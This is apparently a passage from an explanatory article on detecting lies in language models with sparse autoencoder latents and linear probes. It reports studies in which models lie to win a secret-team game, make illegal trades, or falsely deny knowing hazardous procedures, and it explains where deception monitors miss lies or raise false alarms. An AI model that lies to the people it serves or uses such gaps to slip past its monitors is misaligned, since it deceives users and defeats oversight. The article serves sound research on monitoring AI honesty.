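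They selected 1,598 latents whose descriptions matched a list of keywords. For each latent, they took the highest, lowest and average activation over a reply, then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, on these values. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful reply. The pooled latents achieved an AUC of 0.903, compared with 0.993 for a linear probe on the raw activations.

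Cundy and Gleave thought the preselected latents might have an advantage when labelled examples were scarce, but the probe also did much better with only 300 examples. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the probe used only the last token of each reply. Still, it shows that the pooled latents were a less useful summary than the raw activations at a single token from the same kind of reply.

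A probe with a high AUC can still involve a difficult trade-off between catching lies and avoiding false alarms. The raw probe caught about half the lies while falsely flagging 0.1% of truthful replies. If 1% of replies were lies, a reply flagged at that setting would have an 83% chance of being a lie. To catch more than 99% of lies, the probe had to falsely flag more than 10% of truthful replies, and a flagged reply would then have at most about a 9% chance of being a lie.

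The keyword list explains some of what the pool contained. It included "truth", "honest", "evidence", "accurate" and "probable" alongside "deceit" and "fraud". Some keywords were only parts of words, such as "decept", so a search for "forge" may have matched descriptions that mention forgetting. The result is therefore better described as a test of latents with loosely related labels than of deception features.

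Logistic regression doesn't require deciding in advance how many concepts the latents stand for. If two latents are duplicates, it can divide a weight between them without changing the score, and if one latent only repeats another's false alarms, training can reduce its weight. But this depends on having labelled lies like those the detector will later be used on.

A simpler rule is to sound an alarm if any member of the group fires. If the two features from the opening example are independent, this rule catches 84% of lies and gives false alarms on 2% of honest answers, compared with 60% and 1% if they are duplicates. With 1,598 independent latents, each firing on 1% of honest answers, the alarm would sound on almost every honest answer.

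### Lies without the expected features

A group of features chosen by their labels can also fail to respond to a lie. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) placed language models near the end of a game in which players belong to secret teams. Each model led the Fascist team, and the other players demanded to know its allegiance. The game had a law against lying, but the winner could pardon the offence, so lying was the best way to win. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

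They then examined some of the lies with Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma models. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not fire on most of the lies. Only one latent, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. It might help detect lies, but only if it fires more often on lies than on true answers. Because the game is about secret roles, it could fire equally often on both.

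DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B using more than 100 features with labels related to deception. In a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs, the model kept lying about its team whether they turned the features up or down. They could stop the model from mentioning bananas by turning down banana features, so the tool could control at least some topics.

Their other experiment seemed more successful. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and found that the combined activity of many unlabelled latents separated cases where it made the trade from cases where it refused. But making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it. In a smaller model's SAE, the latents that differed most concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. The separation could therefore reflect whether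 the model was trading or refusing, so it doesn't show that the latents detected deception.

### Wrong labels, absorption or different kinds of lie

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the silent latents may be wrongly labelled, or that deception may be spread over many parts of the network instead of having features of its own. The evidence for the first explanation is strong in one respect. A latent labelled "deception" may respond to stories about deception rather than to the act of deceiving, and Anthropic had to filter out such cases in its own monitoring. But some of the features in the Mythos Preview episodes fired on comments that didn't mention concealment or rule-breaking, so some features with such labels do respond to behaviour.

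Feature absorption could also cause missed lies, for instance if a latent for bluffing in games had absorbed part of a general deception latent. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not test this, but their steering results count somewhat against it. Absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction largely intact, so adding or subtracting that direction should still affect lying. The evidence is indirect because they steered a different model, and the tool may have only turned features off, which has no effect on a latent that is already inactive, rather than subtracting their directions.

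Another possible explanation is that the researchers expected one concept because English has the single word "deception". The latents' labels include misinformation in the news, false political speech and betrayal. These are different things, and there is no obvious reason why a latent for any of them should fire when a player bluffs in a game.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested how much the kind of lie used to train a probe matters. They trained linear probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations from DolusChat, then tested them on other kinds of deception. They used activations from 20% and 66% of the way through the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small 3.1. The table shows which training examples worked best for each test.

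| What the model lies about | At 20% depth | At 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a human or an AI | Exaggerations | Fabrications |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | None from DolusChat | None from DolusChat |
| The answer to a question about biological or cyber weapons | Fabrications | Omissions |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | Omissions | Omissions |

Training on all three kinds together was never the best choice, and on average it was the worst at the earlier layer. We would expect this if the three kinds of lie had partly different directions and a single probe could not match them all. But if each training set had the same total size, the mixed set would also have contained fewer examples of each kind. Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

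They also compared raw activations with the full set of latents from an SAE for Gemma 2 27B. Over the four tests, linear probes averaged about 0.50 on raw activations and 0.48 on SAE latents, so limiting the detector to SAE latents did not seem to lose much information. But random guessing would score 0.5, so this is weaker evidence against absorption as a cause of missed lies than it would be if the detectors had worked well.

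On the test where Mistral denies knowing how to do something hazardous, a linear probe scored 0.14 at the earlier layer and 0.13 at the later one, so it rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies about 86% of the time. A probe trained on part of this test, using activations from a follow-up question, scored about 0.95 on the rest, so the lies were still detectable in principle. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these denials in nearly the opposite way from a direct fabrication.

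The probe may instead have learned something about tone. In several DolusChat examples, the model admits a problem when it is truthful and says that everything is fine when it lies. A model that falsely claims not to know how to make a weapon sounds more like the truthful replies, because it appears to admit a limitation. These denials also resemble refusals, which have features of their own. The result therefore supports using separate detectors for different kinds of lie more clearly than it supports the existence of separate deception features inside the model.

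In either case, combining detectors because they share the label "deception" can make a monitor worse. Averaging this probe's score with the score of a detector for false denials would make many of those lies look more honest.
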